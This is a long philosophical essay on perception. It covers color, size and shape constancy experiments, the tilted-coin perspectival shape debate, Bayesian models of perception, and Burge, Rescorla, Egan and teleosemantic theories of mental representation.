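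Earlier studies of color constancy had produced values from 15 to 80 percent. Gegenfurtner and colleagues tested it in an ordinary room. They asked 16 members of their psychology department to bring in familiar objects, such as a green scarf and a pink toy hippo, and took the objects away. Over several weeks, the participants picked the color of their object from memory out of 1,600 chips, in daylight and with four colored filters on the window. The mean Brunswik ratio was 93.9 percent and the median 99.2 percent. In nine out of ten cases, people chose the same chip as in plain daylight or one of its immediate neighbors, so their choices were about as consistent as their memory allowed.

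Constancy is much worse with fewer cues. In an experiment by Flachot and colleagues, people viewed rendered scenes on a screen and matched a patch in shadow to one in the light. The seven observers left after exclusions had a mean Thouless ratio of 0.32 (the paper later gives it as 0.38). When the experimenters fixed the luminance around the two patches so that local contrast no longer helped, the mean ratio dropped to 0.09. Removing shadows and shading made little difference, though, and some people didn't notice that the shadows were missing. *The Reality of a Head-Mounted Display (HMD) Environment Tested via Lightness Perception* reports better lightness constancy in a virtual reality headset, with Brunswik ratios between about 74 and 85 percent.

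The surroundings affect perceived color in a similar way. Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Kraft and Brainard in which constancy ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on whether people could use local contrast, the average color of the scene and the color of its brightest region. In *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (2026), Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner report that constancy in virtual reality fell when they removed clues from the local surround or the scene average. Seeing many different surfaces also helps. Soranzo and Gilchrist describe early experiments in which constancy was poor for single disks in light and shadow, but almost perfect when each region contained 48 patches.

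Shadows don't necessarily reduce color constancy if the scene is rich enough. In *Human color constancy in cast shadows*, the average constancy index was 1.16 inside a shadow and 1.08 under a single light. Values above 1 mean that people overcorrected. The study had only three observers, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Constancy scores also depend on the instructions. People show less constancy when asked to make two patches look the same than when asked to make them look as if they were cut from the same paper. The second instruction encourages some reasoning about paper and light, so a high score doesn't necessarily measure perception alone. This is a problem for using these scores to test Burge's view, which is about perception and not judgment. Flachot and colleagues tried to limit such reasoning by telling observers that speed counted as well as accuracy.

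### The dress

In February 2015, a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because people could not agree on its colors. Some saw blue and black, the dress's actual colors, and others saw white and gold, even when they were looking at the same screen.

The photograph gives few clues about the lighting. The lighter parts of the dress are bluish in the image, which could mean white cloth in bluish shade or blue cloth in whiter or yellower light. The darker parts are brownish, which could mean gold trim in shade or black trim reflecting a strong warm light. A viewer whose visual system attributes the blue to the light discounts it and sees white and gold, while one whose visual system attributes it to the cloth sees blue and black.

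Researchers still have to explain why a given person sees the dress one way or the other. Morimoto mentions a model that infers the color of the light from how color and luminance are distributed together across a scene, and says it can account for these individual differences. Gegenfurtner and colleagues think the dress shows what happens when clues about the light and the scene are insufficient, and that the uproar shows how rare such disagreements are in ordinary life. Burge allows that different visual systems can respond to the same light with different percepts, and the dress is a real case of this.

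### Rescaling and assuming

Multiplying a cone's response by a gain and dividing one luminance by another are both just rescaling, and neither assumes anything about the environment. The process makes assumptions when it sets the gains as if the world were gray on average, discards gradual changes as if lighting caused them, groups surfaces as if they shared the same light, or treats the highest luminance as white. When one of these assumptions is false, the output tends to be wrong. Balthazar gives an example in which a white surface with a reflectance of 1 receives 3 units of light and a gray surface with a reflectance of 0.5 receives 9. They send 3 and 4.5 units to the eye, so a system that treats the highest luminance as white will see the gray surface as white.

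The visual system can also make an assumption about lighting without estimating the light. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues note that people can have good color constancy while being rather bad at judging the color of the illumination. Anchoring only requires grouping surfaces that share a light, whatever that light is.

Rescaling is harder to distinguish from assuming in the case of receptor adaptation. Dividing a cone's response by its recent average may serve only to keep the cone within its working range, but the same calculation is also how one applies the gray-world assumption. If the division only prevents overload, it can be explained without mentioning surfaces. So adaptation on its own gives Burge little support, even though it contributes a good deal to color constancy.

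The experiments on shadows and depth support his view better. A fixed rescaling of the light from Gilchrist's gray square could not explain why it looked much darker through the opening in the screen. The visual system has to treat the same step in luminance differently depending on whether the rest of the scene suggests a change in the lighting or in the surface.

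## How human vision recovers size and shape

Luminance depends on both reflectance and illumination. Similarly, the size of an object's image on the retina depends on both the object's size and its distance, and the outline of the image depends on both the object's shape and its slant. To see size and shape correctly, the visual system has to allow for distance and slant.

### Size, distance and visual angle

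The *visual angle* of an object is the angle between two lines drawn from the eye to its opposite edges. For an object of size *S* that faces the eye at a distance *D*, it is

θ = 2 arctan(S / 2D)

A person 1.8 meters tall standing 10 meters away has a visual angle of 2 arctan(1.8/20), or about 10.3 degrees. A figure 0.18 meters tall at 1 meter has exactly the same angle, 2 arctan(0.18/2). *The turn of the dice* quotes a simpler rule from Euclid, that angular size is inversely proportional to distance. This works well for small angles. At 20 meters the person fills about 5.2 degrees, roughly half as much as at 10 meters. At 1 meter, Euclid's rule would give 103 degrees, but the person fills only 84.

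People do not look ten times as tall when they come ten times as close. Strandenæs (2015), in *Reflecting Nature*, describes the psychologist Irvin Rock's 1975 account. Rock granted that things look somewhat smaller at a distance, but they shrink far less than their retinal images do. He also separated two questions: why a thing keeps looking the same size as it moves, and why it looks the particular size it does.

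Rearranging the formula suggests an answer to both:

S = 2D tan(θ/2)

A person's perceived size stays the same at different distances as long as the visual system estimates those distances correctly. The estimate can draw on the texture of the ground, converging lines, differences between the two eyes' images, or how far the eyes turn inward. An error in estimated distance changes perceived size by the same proportion. Someone who judges a 1.8-meter person to be 8 meters away instead of 10 should see that person as 1.44 meters tall.

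Rock thought that perceptual systems internally represent principles like this one and draw inferences from them. Burge holds that vision only has to conform to the principle. It is hard to decide between these views by measuring perceived size, because both predict the same sizes.

### Afterimages and dark corridors

Afterimages show how distance alone affects perceived size. If you stare at a bright lamp and then look away, a patch of your retina stays adapted, and you see a spot wherever you look. The patch doesn't change size, so θ is fixed and, by the formula, the spot's perceived size is proportional to the distance of the surface behind it. This is *Emmert's law*, after the Swiss ophthalmologist Emil Emmert, who described it in 1881. A 2-degree afterimage should look about 1.7 centimeters wide on a card half a meter away and about 17 centimeters wide on a wall at 5 meters. Afterimages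 do seem to grow in this way, although there is no spot on the card or the wall.

In 1941 the American psychologists Alfred Holway and Edwin Boring took the opposite approach and removed information about distance. Their observer sat where two corridors met. In one corridor they placed a lit disc at various distances, making it larger the farther away it was so that its visual angle stayed the same. The other corridor held a disc at a fixed distance, and the observer adjusted its size until the two discs looked equal. If the constant visual angle is 1 degree, the first disc has to be about 5 centimeters wide at 3 meters and 52 centimeters wide at 30 meters. An observer who judges by visual angle will choose the same setting both times, while one who judges by physical size will make the second setting ten times as large as the first.

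With a normal view of the corridor, the settings followed physical size closely, even with one eye shut. When observers looked through a small hole, the settings began to fall short of it. When black cloth also hid the reflections along the corridor walls, the settings nearly matched visual angle.

When people lose the distance cues, they can match a disc's visual angle through ordinary size perception that gets the distance wrong. If the darkened discs in Holway and Boring's experiment all seem to be about the same distance away, the formula gives them all about the same size, because they have the same visual angle. The results therefore don't show that people without distance cues see the visual angle instead of size.

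### Perceived size in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. It maps the visual field, with neighboring patches of cortex responding to neighboring places in view. Researchers had assumed that this map depended only on the retina, so that two images of equal size on the retina would always activate equal areas of V1.

Murray, Boyaci and Kersten (2006), in *The representation of perceived angular size in human primary visual cortex*, showed observers a computer-drawn hallway with one sphere near the front and another near the back. Both spheres spanned 6.5 degrees of visual angle. Observers adjusted the front sphere until they judged that the two images would overlap perfectly if moved to the same spot on the screen. They saw the back sphere as at least 17 percent wider. Five people also looked at the center of each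 sphere in turn while in a brain scanner. The activity caused by the back sphere extended about 20 percent farther out on V1's map of the visual field. Two flat discs on a gray screen, one of which really was 25 percent wider, produced about the same difference. When the researchers replaced the hallway with little more than two converging lines, the illusion weakened and the difference in V1 dropped to 9 percent.

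Ni, Murray and Horwitz (2014), in *Object-centered shifts of receptive field positions in monkey primary visual cortex*, looked for the same effect in single neurons. Each neuron in V1 has a *receptive field*, the small region of the visual field to which it responds. According to *Size Constancy Mechanisms*, the monkeys looked at rings in a drawn corridor, and the receptive fields shifted toward the center of a ring at the back and away from the center of one at the front. An inward shift would make the cortical response larger, because neurons that normally respond to places just outside the ring would now respond to its edge.

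V1 probably doesn't work out the depth by itself. Perspective and texture extend over large parts of a scene, and Murray and colleagues suspect that higher areas work out the depth and send it back. They also caution that brain scans may pick up the input to V1 neurons and not their firing. Fang, Boyaci and colleagues (2008) reported in *Attention-dependent representation of a size illusion in human V1* that the effect depends on attention. In *Behavioral examination of the role of the primary visual cortex*, Yoo and Joo (2023) flashed a second image to disrupt the exchange between V1 and higher areas. The hallway illusion stayed just as strong if people had seen the empty hallway beforehand. So V1 may be able to sustain some of the illusion once the depth has been worked out, although Yoo and Joo measured only what people saw, not their brain activity.

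Differences between people also suggest that V1 is involved in perceiving size. Moutsiana, de Haas and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical idiosyncrasies predict the perception of object size*, found that individual biases in judging size correlate with the spatial tuning of groups of neurons. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger or smaller depending on the size of the circles around it. Schwarzkopf and Rees (2013), in *Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1*, found that the strength of this illusion correlates with the area of a person's V1, but the ability to tell sizes apart does not.

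V1 activity does not always match how things look. In *The human primary visual cortex (V1) encodes the perceived position*, Ho and Schwarzkopf (2022) found activity that matched the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, but not the curveball illusion, in which a moving object seems to veer off its real path.

For Burge, the most interesting part of the Murray experiment may be that observers were told to match the images and ignore the sizes of the spheres, but the depth of the hallway still affected their answers. Burge and Burge cite this as a case in which people try to report a feature of the retinal image but give a compromise between it and the distal property. They also warn against treating neural activity that correlates with something as a perceptual representation of it. The activity in V1 shows that the visual system combines depth with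 image size early on, as objectification requires, but not that this activity is itself accurate or inaccurate about anything.

### Shape and slant

A circular plate that faces you has a circular outline. If it turns away by an angle σ, the outline narrows to an ellipse, and for a plate that isn't too close,

height of outline / width of outline ≈ cos σ

At 60 degrees the ratio is 0.5, so the plate has the same outline as an elliptical plate that faces you and is half as high as it is wide. To recover the real proportions, the visual system can divide the ratio in the image by the cosine of the slant, which gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, a circle. If it takes the slant to be only 45 degrees, it gets 0.5/0.71, or about 0.7, and the plate should look slightly oval.

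In the early 1930s the British psychologist Robert Thouless asked people to match the shapes of tilted discs. They tended to choose ellipses rounder than the projected outline but narrower than the real disc. He called this "phenomenal regression to the real object", and he expressed its strength with the logarithmic ratio that researchers now also use for lightness. If someone picks an ellipse of 0.7 for the plate at 60 degrees, the ratio is

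(log 0.7 − log 0.5) / (log 1 − log 0.5) ≈ 0.49

which is about halfway between the outline and the plate.

A compromise like this could mean that people see both shapes and settle on something in between, or that they underestimated the slant, since a slant of 45 degrees would also give an answer of 0.7. We can't tell which from the matches alone. But the matches show that most people have trouble reporting the outline, which would be odd if they simply perceived it. Burge and Burge add that training can remove the bias. Painters learn to draw the ellipse that a slanted plate projects, and the Burges think painters do this by becoming aware of something they sense but don't perceive.

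### Tilted coins

Philosophers have argued for centuries about how a slanted plate looks. John Locke held that we see only a flat, shaded oval and judge from habit that the object is round. At the other extreme, Eric Schwitzgebel wrote in 2006 that a tilted coin looks "not elliptical at all, in any sense". Many recent philosophers think the coin looks both round and elliptical.

Morales, Bax and Firestone (2020), in *Sustained Representation of Perspectival Shape*, ran the coin experiments mentioned earlier to get evidence that did not depend on introspection. Morales, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, explains their reasoning with the example of a bookshelf. A red book is harder to find among orange books than among green ones because red and orange look alike. If a tilted circular coin looks elliptical in some way, it should also slow the search for a real ellipse. People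 did take longer to find the ellipse when the circular coin was tilted than when it faced them. The delay also appeared with moving coins, with squares and trapezoids, and with physical coins cut from wood.

The Burges objected that shading, visible rims and other cues differed between the conditions. They also found in the data that people had made more mistakes with the tilted coin. In the first experiment, accuracy was 94.6 percent with the tilted circle and 98.5 percent with the head-on one. Across the experiments, larger delays went with larger drops in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. The Burges saw this as the familiar pattern of a harder task and thought it needed no new explanation.

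Morales and Firestone reply in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity* that they would expect more mistakes if the coins look alike. Slower but more accurate answers would have been a problem for their view, since people might then just have been taking more care. They also point out that a visible rim or darker shading on one coin makes it easier to tell from the other, so these differences can't explain why the task got harder. They seem to be right about both points.

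But the Burges have a better version of the objection. When both coins face the viewer, people can tell them apart by their outlines. When the circle is tilted so that the outlines match, people have to rely on shading and other cues, which may be weaker and slower to use. Morales and Firestone admit that this would be a real problem, but they reply that the delay remained when people had to look for a full second before responding. It also remained when the wooden coins stood in plain view for nearly half an hour, after everyone had identified the shapes perfectly without time pressure. These people had very likely worked out which coin was round.

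Even so, the delay could arise before anyone consciously sees the coins. Henke and Weksler (2024), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, note that people begin a search by quickly filtering everything in view. If this filter lets through anything with an elliptical outline, people have to check the tilted circle as well as the target, but not the head-on circle. Other experiments have found that cues people never consciously see can steer their search, as long as the cues fit what they are looking for. Henke and Weksler have no direct evidence that the filter uses outlines, but their explanation fits the coin results as well as shared appearance does. In his commentary on Morales's essay, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen makes the related point that reaction time includes every step from the eye to the key press, so it can't show at which step the outline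 matters.

The Burges read the 2020 paper as proposing a new entity, a "perspectival shape" located somewhere between the object and the retina. They rejected this proposal, arguing that the coin experiments don't support it and that the retinal image already explains everything such a shape could explain. They also argued that no experiment on humans could distinguish a perspectival shape from the retinal image, because the distance from lens to retina is fixed. In some fish this distance changes, so the Burges think a similar test might be possible for size. Morales and Firestone answer that they never proposed such an entity. They claim only that the tilted circle and the ellipse share some aspect of their appearance, which philosophers like Schwitzgebel deny.

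The Burges accept that people are "commonly aware of some elliptical shape" when they look at a slanted plate. They don't think this settles whether anyone perceives the ellipse, because sensing can be conscious and perceiving can be unconscious. They take the ellipse to be part of *how* the visual state represents the round plate. Morales and Firestone's cautious claim is compatible with this, but the 2020 paper's bolder wording, that mechanisms of perception represent perspectival shapes, suggests the ellipse is also part of *what* the state represents.

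If the bolder reading were correct, vision would attribute to the plate something that changes as the viewer moves. Burge's criterion would still hold, because it requires only that a sensory system have constancies, and vision has many. But he would find it harder to claim that features that depend on viewpoint are merely sensed, not perceived.

Morales and Firestone suggest a way to test the difference. When people glimpse a red square and a green triangle, they sometimes report a green square, because the visual system has attached a color to the wrong object. If vision attributes the ellipse to the tilted coin as a feature, it might occasionally attach the ellipse to a neighboring object in the same way. This should not happen if the ellipse is only part of how vision represents a round coin.

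## Whether vision science needs accuracy conditions

The experiments on lightness, size and shape compare what people see with what is in front of them. Burge thinks this practice gives strong reason to believe that representation is real.

His argument in the lecture that Barcellos translates is roughly this. The psychology of perception, a mature science, explains how we perceive things correctly and when we fall into illusions. Its explanations refer to states that can be accurate or inaccurate, and nobody seems able to remove the accuracy conditions without losing part of the explanation. Since science is our best basis for judging what kinds of things exist, we should accept that states with accuracy conditions exist.

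In the interview by Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, Burge adds that psychologists don't need to define representation in terms of physics or biology before using it. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan tried to define it this way, but Burge says none of them understood the science of perception deeply. He allows that scientists might one day reduce representation to something else, but he finds the philosophers' proposals not specific enough. Neural explanations on their own, for example, don't show how brain activity relates to the wider environment.

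The weak point is the claim that explanations in vision science need accuracy conditions. A critic can doubt this while agreeing that the science is successful. Looking at some of its best explanations, many of which are Bayesian, helps to judge whether the critic is right.

### Choosing between two papers

Bayesian models treat perception as a way of dealing with uncertainty. As Rescorla explains in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, the perceptual system starts with a *prior*, which says how probable each hypothesis about the environment is before the stimulus arrives. The *likelihood* is how probable the stimulus would be if a given hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis in light of the stimulus:

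posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

The white paper in the shade and the black paper in the sun both send 90 units of light to the eye. Suppose their priors are 0.2 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.75 covers scenes that would not send 90 units. (This ignores the gray paper and all the other combinations that would.) The two likelihoods are equal, so they cancel out, and the posterior is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 for the white paper and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for the black one. The difference comes entirely from the prior.

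Now suppose the edge of the dim region is blurred. Shadows often have blurred edges and sheets of paper rarely do, so let the likelihood of a blurred edge be 0.6 for the white paper in the shade and 0.1 for the black paper. The posterior for the white paper rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.125 = 0.96

If the edge were sharp instead, the likelihoods would be 0.4 and 0.9, and the posterior for the white paper would be only 0.64.

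People see one shade and not a list of probabilities, so the model also needs a rule for choosing an estimate. One rule picks the most probable hypothesis, which here gives white, with a reflectance of 0.9. Another takes the average weighted by the posterior. With the blurred edge this gives 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.09, or about 0.87. With posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 it would give about 0.74, a light gray that matches neither paper. According to Rescorla, the rule in most Bayesian models is to maximize expected utility, where the utility of an estimate usually depends on how close it is to the true value. In some models the estimate is chosen at random according to the posterior, so here it would be white 96 times out of 100.

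The same calculation covers correct perception and illusion. If the paper is white, the estimate is about right. If the paper is black and something blurs its edge, the calculation is the same but the estimate is badly wrong.

### Why faint things seem slow

Similarly, a low-contrast pattern, such as faint gray stripes on a gray background, usually seems to move more slowly than a high-contrast one moving at the same speed. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson proposed an explanation in 2002. According to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, their model assumes that motion measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more probable than fast motion, with a bell-shaped prior centered on zero speed.

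In the simplest case, with motion along one line and a bell-shaped likelihood around the measured speed *m*, the best estimate is

estimate = m × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the prior and σ² is the variance of the measurement. Suppose a pattern moves at 10 degrees of visual angle per second, the measurement happens to be correct, and τ² is 100. If the contrast is high and σ² is 25, the estimate is 8 degrees per second. If the contrast is low and σ² is 100, the estimate is only 5. The noisier the measurement, the more the prior pulls the estimate toward zero.

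The model is attractive mainly because one assumption accounts for many illusions. It also predicts, at least qualitatively, mistakes about the direction in which lines, a thin rhombus, and plaids made from two overlapping sets of stripes are moving. Psychologists had previously lacked a single explanation for these.

The evidence since then has been mixed. *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* reports that most studies have found the effect of contrast, but that it could be a limitation or artifact of the visual system. In a cortical area that processes motion, slow patterns at low contrast strongly activate cells tuned to high speeds. *Foggy perception slows us down* points out that this by itself would make faint things look too fast. A bias toward slow speeds when overall activity is low might reconcile this finding with the contrast effect. Rescorla also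 cites a 2011 experiment by Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès in which exposure to fast-moving patterns quickly changed how people perceived motion, as expected if the prior adapts.

*But Still It Moves: Static Image Statistics Underlie How We See Motion* (2020) describes a more direct test. If people rely on a slow-speed prior, then making a pattern less reliable in any way should make it look slower, even at the same contrast. The paper favors a rival hypothesis, based on a neural network called MotionNet, that people have learned a relationship between speed and contrast itself. In that case, only a change in contrast should affect how fast the pattern looks.

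If the rival explanation is right, the best-known Bayesian explanation of an illusion gets the mechanism wrong. But both sides agree that people see faint things as moving more slowly than they really are, and that this needs explaining. So Burge's argument doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

### Are the priors real?

Rescorla is committed to a claim about the mechanism because he is a realist about successful Bayesian models. He thinks they are at least roughly true descriptions of what happens in the mind. On his view, priors and posteriors are real mental states that cause the final estimate. An instrumentalist would say only that the perceptual system behaves *as if* it had priors, and would treat the model as a convenient summary of which stimuli lead to which percepts.

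Rescorla argues that a theory's success in explaining things is a reason to think it is roughly true, the same argument most people accept for subatomic particles. One of his examples is path integration, or *dead reckoning*, which people use as well as ants. In virtual reality, people often overshoot their target. The traditional explanation was that they gradually lose track of some of the distance they have covered. In 2018 Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues suggested instead that a slow-speed prior makes people underestimate their own speed. Unlike the traditional explanation, this predicts more overshooting when there are fewer visual signs of movement, which is what they found.

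The philosopher Ned Block is skeptical. In *If perception is probabilistic, why does it not seem probabilistic?* (2018), he asks why ordinary conscious perception doesn't reflect the full range of probabilities that such models contain. In later work, which Rescorla quotes, he cites an experiment on pea plants with roots in two pots. Both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but the level was steady in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful and in the variable pot when they were scarce. This matches decision theory, although plants presumably don't represent probabilities. Perhaps vision also evolved to produce such results without representing probabilities.

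Rescorla replies that nobody has offered a Bayesian model of the pea plants, let alone one that explains several different results with numerical precision. This seems right, but it only shows that the plants are a poor comparison. His better argument is that people's estimates change as they would if the priors were changing. Petzschner and Glasauer (2011) had people travel a distance in virtual reality and then reproduce it. Some sessions used mostly short distances and others used long ones, and people's answers drifted toward the average for the session, even though they got no feedback after the first few practice trials. A realist can say that the prior changed to fit recent experience. Block answers that whatever simulates a prior might also simulate a change of prior. Rescorla thinks Block has promised an explanation but not yet given one.

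A simple running average of recent distances, mixed into each new estimate, would also pull answers toward the middle. But it would need a further rule to set the strength of the pull in each situation, and Rescorla says the Bayesian models predict that strength closely. So he has a decent case for priors, though not a conclusive one, especially as neuroscientists haven't settled on how a brain would store them.

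Burge doesn't need the priors to be real in this sense, because he doesn't think formation laws are inferences that the visual system draws. On his view, a bias toward slow speeds could be a regularity in how visual states form, without any state that assigns probabilities to speeds. The resulting percept would still attribute a speed to the object, and that attribution could be wrong. One can therefore be an instrumentalist about priors and agree with Burge about perception.

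Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, objects that Burge's argument needs evidence that perceptual systems have the function of representing, and that the success and mathematical rigor of Bayesian models don't provide it. This objection limits how much Rescorla can help Burge.

### Content as a gloss

Rescorla thinks the models do supply this evidence. He says an illusion is a perceptual state that represents the environment inaccurately, so a science that explains illusions presupposes states with accuracy conditions. The explanations also refer to what the states represent. A prior that favors slow speeds has to be about speeds, or it couldn't explain why people underestimate them.

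Frances Egan disagrees. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarizes her 2025 book, she says she thinks a computational theory describes causal processes in mathematical terms. The simplest example is a device that adds. We map some of its physical states to the numbers being added and others to their sum, and this tells us how its causal processes are organized. Similarly, Marr described an early stage of vision that takes in light intensities and outputs their rate of change across the image. We can say that its states represent these quantities, but only because we describe the mechanism as computing that function.

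A complete theory also contains what Egan calls an *ecological component*, general facts about the normal environment. For example, certain internal states might reliably occur when there is an edge in the scene. These facts explain why computing the function helps the animal see. When theorists say that a state *represents* an edge, they add a *gloss*, an informal description that suits their purposes. The gloss lets us classify runs of the process as accurate or mistaken. On this view, the state has accuracy conditions only relative to the gloss, and the same kind of state could have had a different content or none.

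Egan is a realist about the brain structures that supposedly carry content, but a pragmatist about the content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two "uneasy bedfellows". Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's position as an alternative both to realism and to fictionalism, which treats representations as useful fictions. Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content and says Egan's gloss amounts to "a way of marketing one's research".

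Rescorla's main objection to Egan concerns units of measurement. A speed of 10 meters per second is also about 32.8 feet per second. Switching units changes the numbers in the mathematical description of a slow-speed prior, but it changes nothing in anyone's mind. So the explanation must depend on the speed that the state represents, not on the numbers.

Rescorla's argument succeeds against a theory that consists only of mathematics. But Egan's theory also relates internal states to real speeds, through the correlations in its ecological component. We can pick out a state as the one that normally occurs when something moves at a certain speed, and that speed is the same whether we measure it in meters or feet per second. Rescorla has shown that the explanation must mention speeds, but he still needs to show that it must mention *represented* speeds.

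### From talk of accuracy to accuracy conditions

Burge agrees that scientists' use of the word "representation" proves nothing, since many of them also apply it to sensory registrations. The philosopher Kathleen Akins, whose work influenced him, argued in 1996 that the function of our temperature sense is to respond to how heat and cold affect the body, not to record temperatures accurately. The question is whether a science would lose something if it stopped talking about accuracy.

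A science can talk about error without assuming that the states it studies have accuracy conditions. An engineer can say that a thermometer reads two degrees too low in cold weather, explain the error by the way the liquid contracts, and correct for it, but the standard of accuracy comes from the people who use the thermometer. Participants in experiments on human vision also make judgments. Someone who says that the faint stripes are slower has said something false, and nearly everyone agrees that statements can be true or false, but it doesn't follow that the visual state behind the statement was inaccurate.

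Research on animals that make no statements is therefore a better test, and it gives Burge less support than one might expect. Although he counts frogs as perceivers, the philosopher Karen Neander, whom Springle cites, found that researchers who study prey-catching in frogs and toads rarely mention what a neuron's activity represents and talk more about whether a response is appropriate. Springle also mentions "active vision", an approach in which engineers build systems to guide particular actions, such as a camera that can follow a suspect without identifying what it is following. She concludes that the success of Marr's approach can't establish that vision has the function of describing the world, because the approach starts from that assumption.

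The frog research doesn't refute Burge, though. It avoids the word "accurate", but whether researchers use that word doesn't show whether a state has accuracy conditions.

The slow-speed model is a fairer test because accuracy seems so central to it. If the prior matches how fast things usually move, then the things that produce an estimate of 5 degrees per second do move at that speed on average. (The estimates are too low for fast things, but fast things are rare.) Egan could therefore describe the illusion without mentioning content, by saying that the faint pattern moves at 10 degrees per second, twice as fast as the things that usually produce the same state. The model would still make the same predictions.

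Burge would object that correlation, causation and biological function don't add up to accuracy, since an unusual cause is not the same as a mistake. He seems right, but Egan claims that the explanation works without accuracy, not that she can recover it from correlations. Rescorla points out that theories without representation have a poor record of explaining illusions. This doesn't help much against Egan, because those were rival theories, such as Gibson's, whereas she keeps the successful models and only reinterprets them.

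Egan's view has its own difficulty, because a state usually correlates with many things. The state that makes a frog snap correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. She says a theorist may choose any of these as the state's content, depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the mechanism itself. A reader of her précis objected that picking out the relevant correlation presupposes an interpretation. Egan replied that researchers do start by describing a capacity in terms of content, but that their eventual explanation need not include any.

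Vision scientists have less freedom in interpreting perceptual states than the frog example suggests. They can vary reflectance and illumination separately and see which one people's responses follow. Burge thinks the science tests claims about content through such checks on what a perceiver can discriminate. The checks rule out many interpretations, and his reading of the results is the most natural one. But they directly establish only which features of the environment the responses follow, and Egan can accept that. To show that accuracy is indispensable, Burge would need an explanation that gets worse when we replace "inaccurate" with "produced by an unusual cause". He would also need something other than the theorist's interests to settle which correlation determines what the frog represents. Many philosophers have looked for that in biological function.

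## Informational and teleosemantic theories: Burge's attack and the replies

The frog's state correlates with many things. Some fact about the frog, not the theorist's choice, has to determine which of them the state represents, and the same fact should explain how the state can misrepresent. Fred Dretske looked for this fact first in information and later in biological function, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the appeal to function in different directions. Theories that explain what a state represents by the functions of the systems that produce or use it are known as *teleosemantics*, and Burge rejects all of them.

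### From indicating to having the function of indicating

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske relied on the kind of correlation that lets smoke carry information about fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives his definition in a slightly later form. A state R *indicates* a condition C if C holds and, given suitable background conditions,

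P(C | R) = 1

This leaves no room for error. Suppose that 95 of every 100 firings of a frog's prey detector come from flies and 5 from pellets that an experimenter throws. Given a firing, the probability of a fly is 0.95, and the probability of a fly or a pellet is 1. The firing therefore indicates a fly or a pellet rather than a fly, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because each apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer informational theories still don't fully solve it.

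Dretske's remedy was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A speedometer stuck at 30 still has the function of indicating the car's speed, and natural selection can give functions to parts of animals. On the usual definition, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its type did that led selection to keep them. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, explains how this works in Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A structure in an animal happens to become active when a feature F is present. It then becomes linked to a movement, such as fleeing, which helps the animal survive. Selection preserves the arrangement, and the structure acquires the functions of indicating F and causing the movement at once. If it later becomes active without F, it misrepresents.

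Dretske saw that this was not enough. In 1986 he discussed marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down to oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their death. If the magnets inside the bacteria have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, this is a natural case of misrepresentation. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error.

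### What the frog needs and what it responds to

Millikan looks at the system that uses a representation, which she calls the *consumer*. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger nearby, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the mechanisms that shoot out the tongue consume it. Those mechanisms have fed frogs only when there was food in front of them, so on Millikan's theory the signal represents frog food. The signal is wrong whenever there is no food, as when the frog snaps at a pellet. It doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it matched the presence of food often enough in the past for snapping to be worthwhile.

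Critics object that this makes the content too specific. A fly would not have helped the frog if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so by this reasoning the signal should represent uninfected food with no crow around. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of matching its signals to such a complicated condition only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about that condition, and nothing reaching the frog's eye does.

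Neander starts instead from the system that produces the state. On her view, a sensory system has *response functions*, meaning that selection favored it for going into certain states in response to certain causes. A state represents the cause that the system is supposed to respond to by going into that state. The frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favored it for responding to nutrition. It responds to small, dark, moving things, and those are what its state represents.

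Neander's main example is the toad, which has midbrain cells, called T5(2) cells, that fire when a worm crawls past. Balthazar explains how to find out which property of the worm they respond to. A strip of cardboard of the right shape, moving lengthwise, would also make them fire, but food without that shape and movement would not, so they respond to the shape and movement. On Neander's theory, then, a frog that snaps at a small dark pellet is not in error. Errors happen when something quite different triggers the state. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

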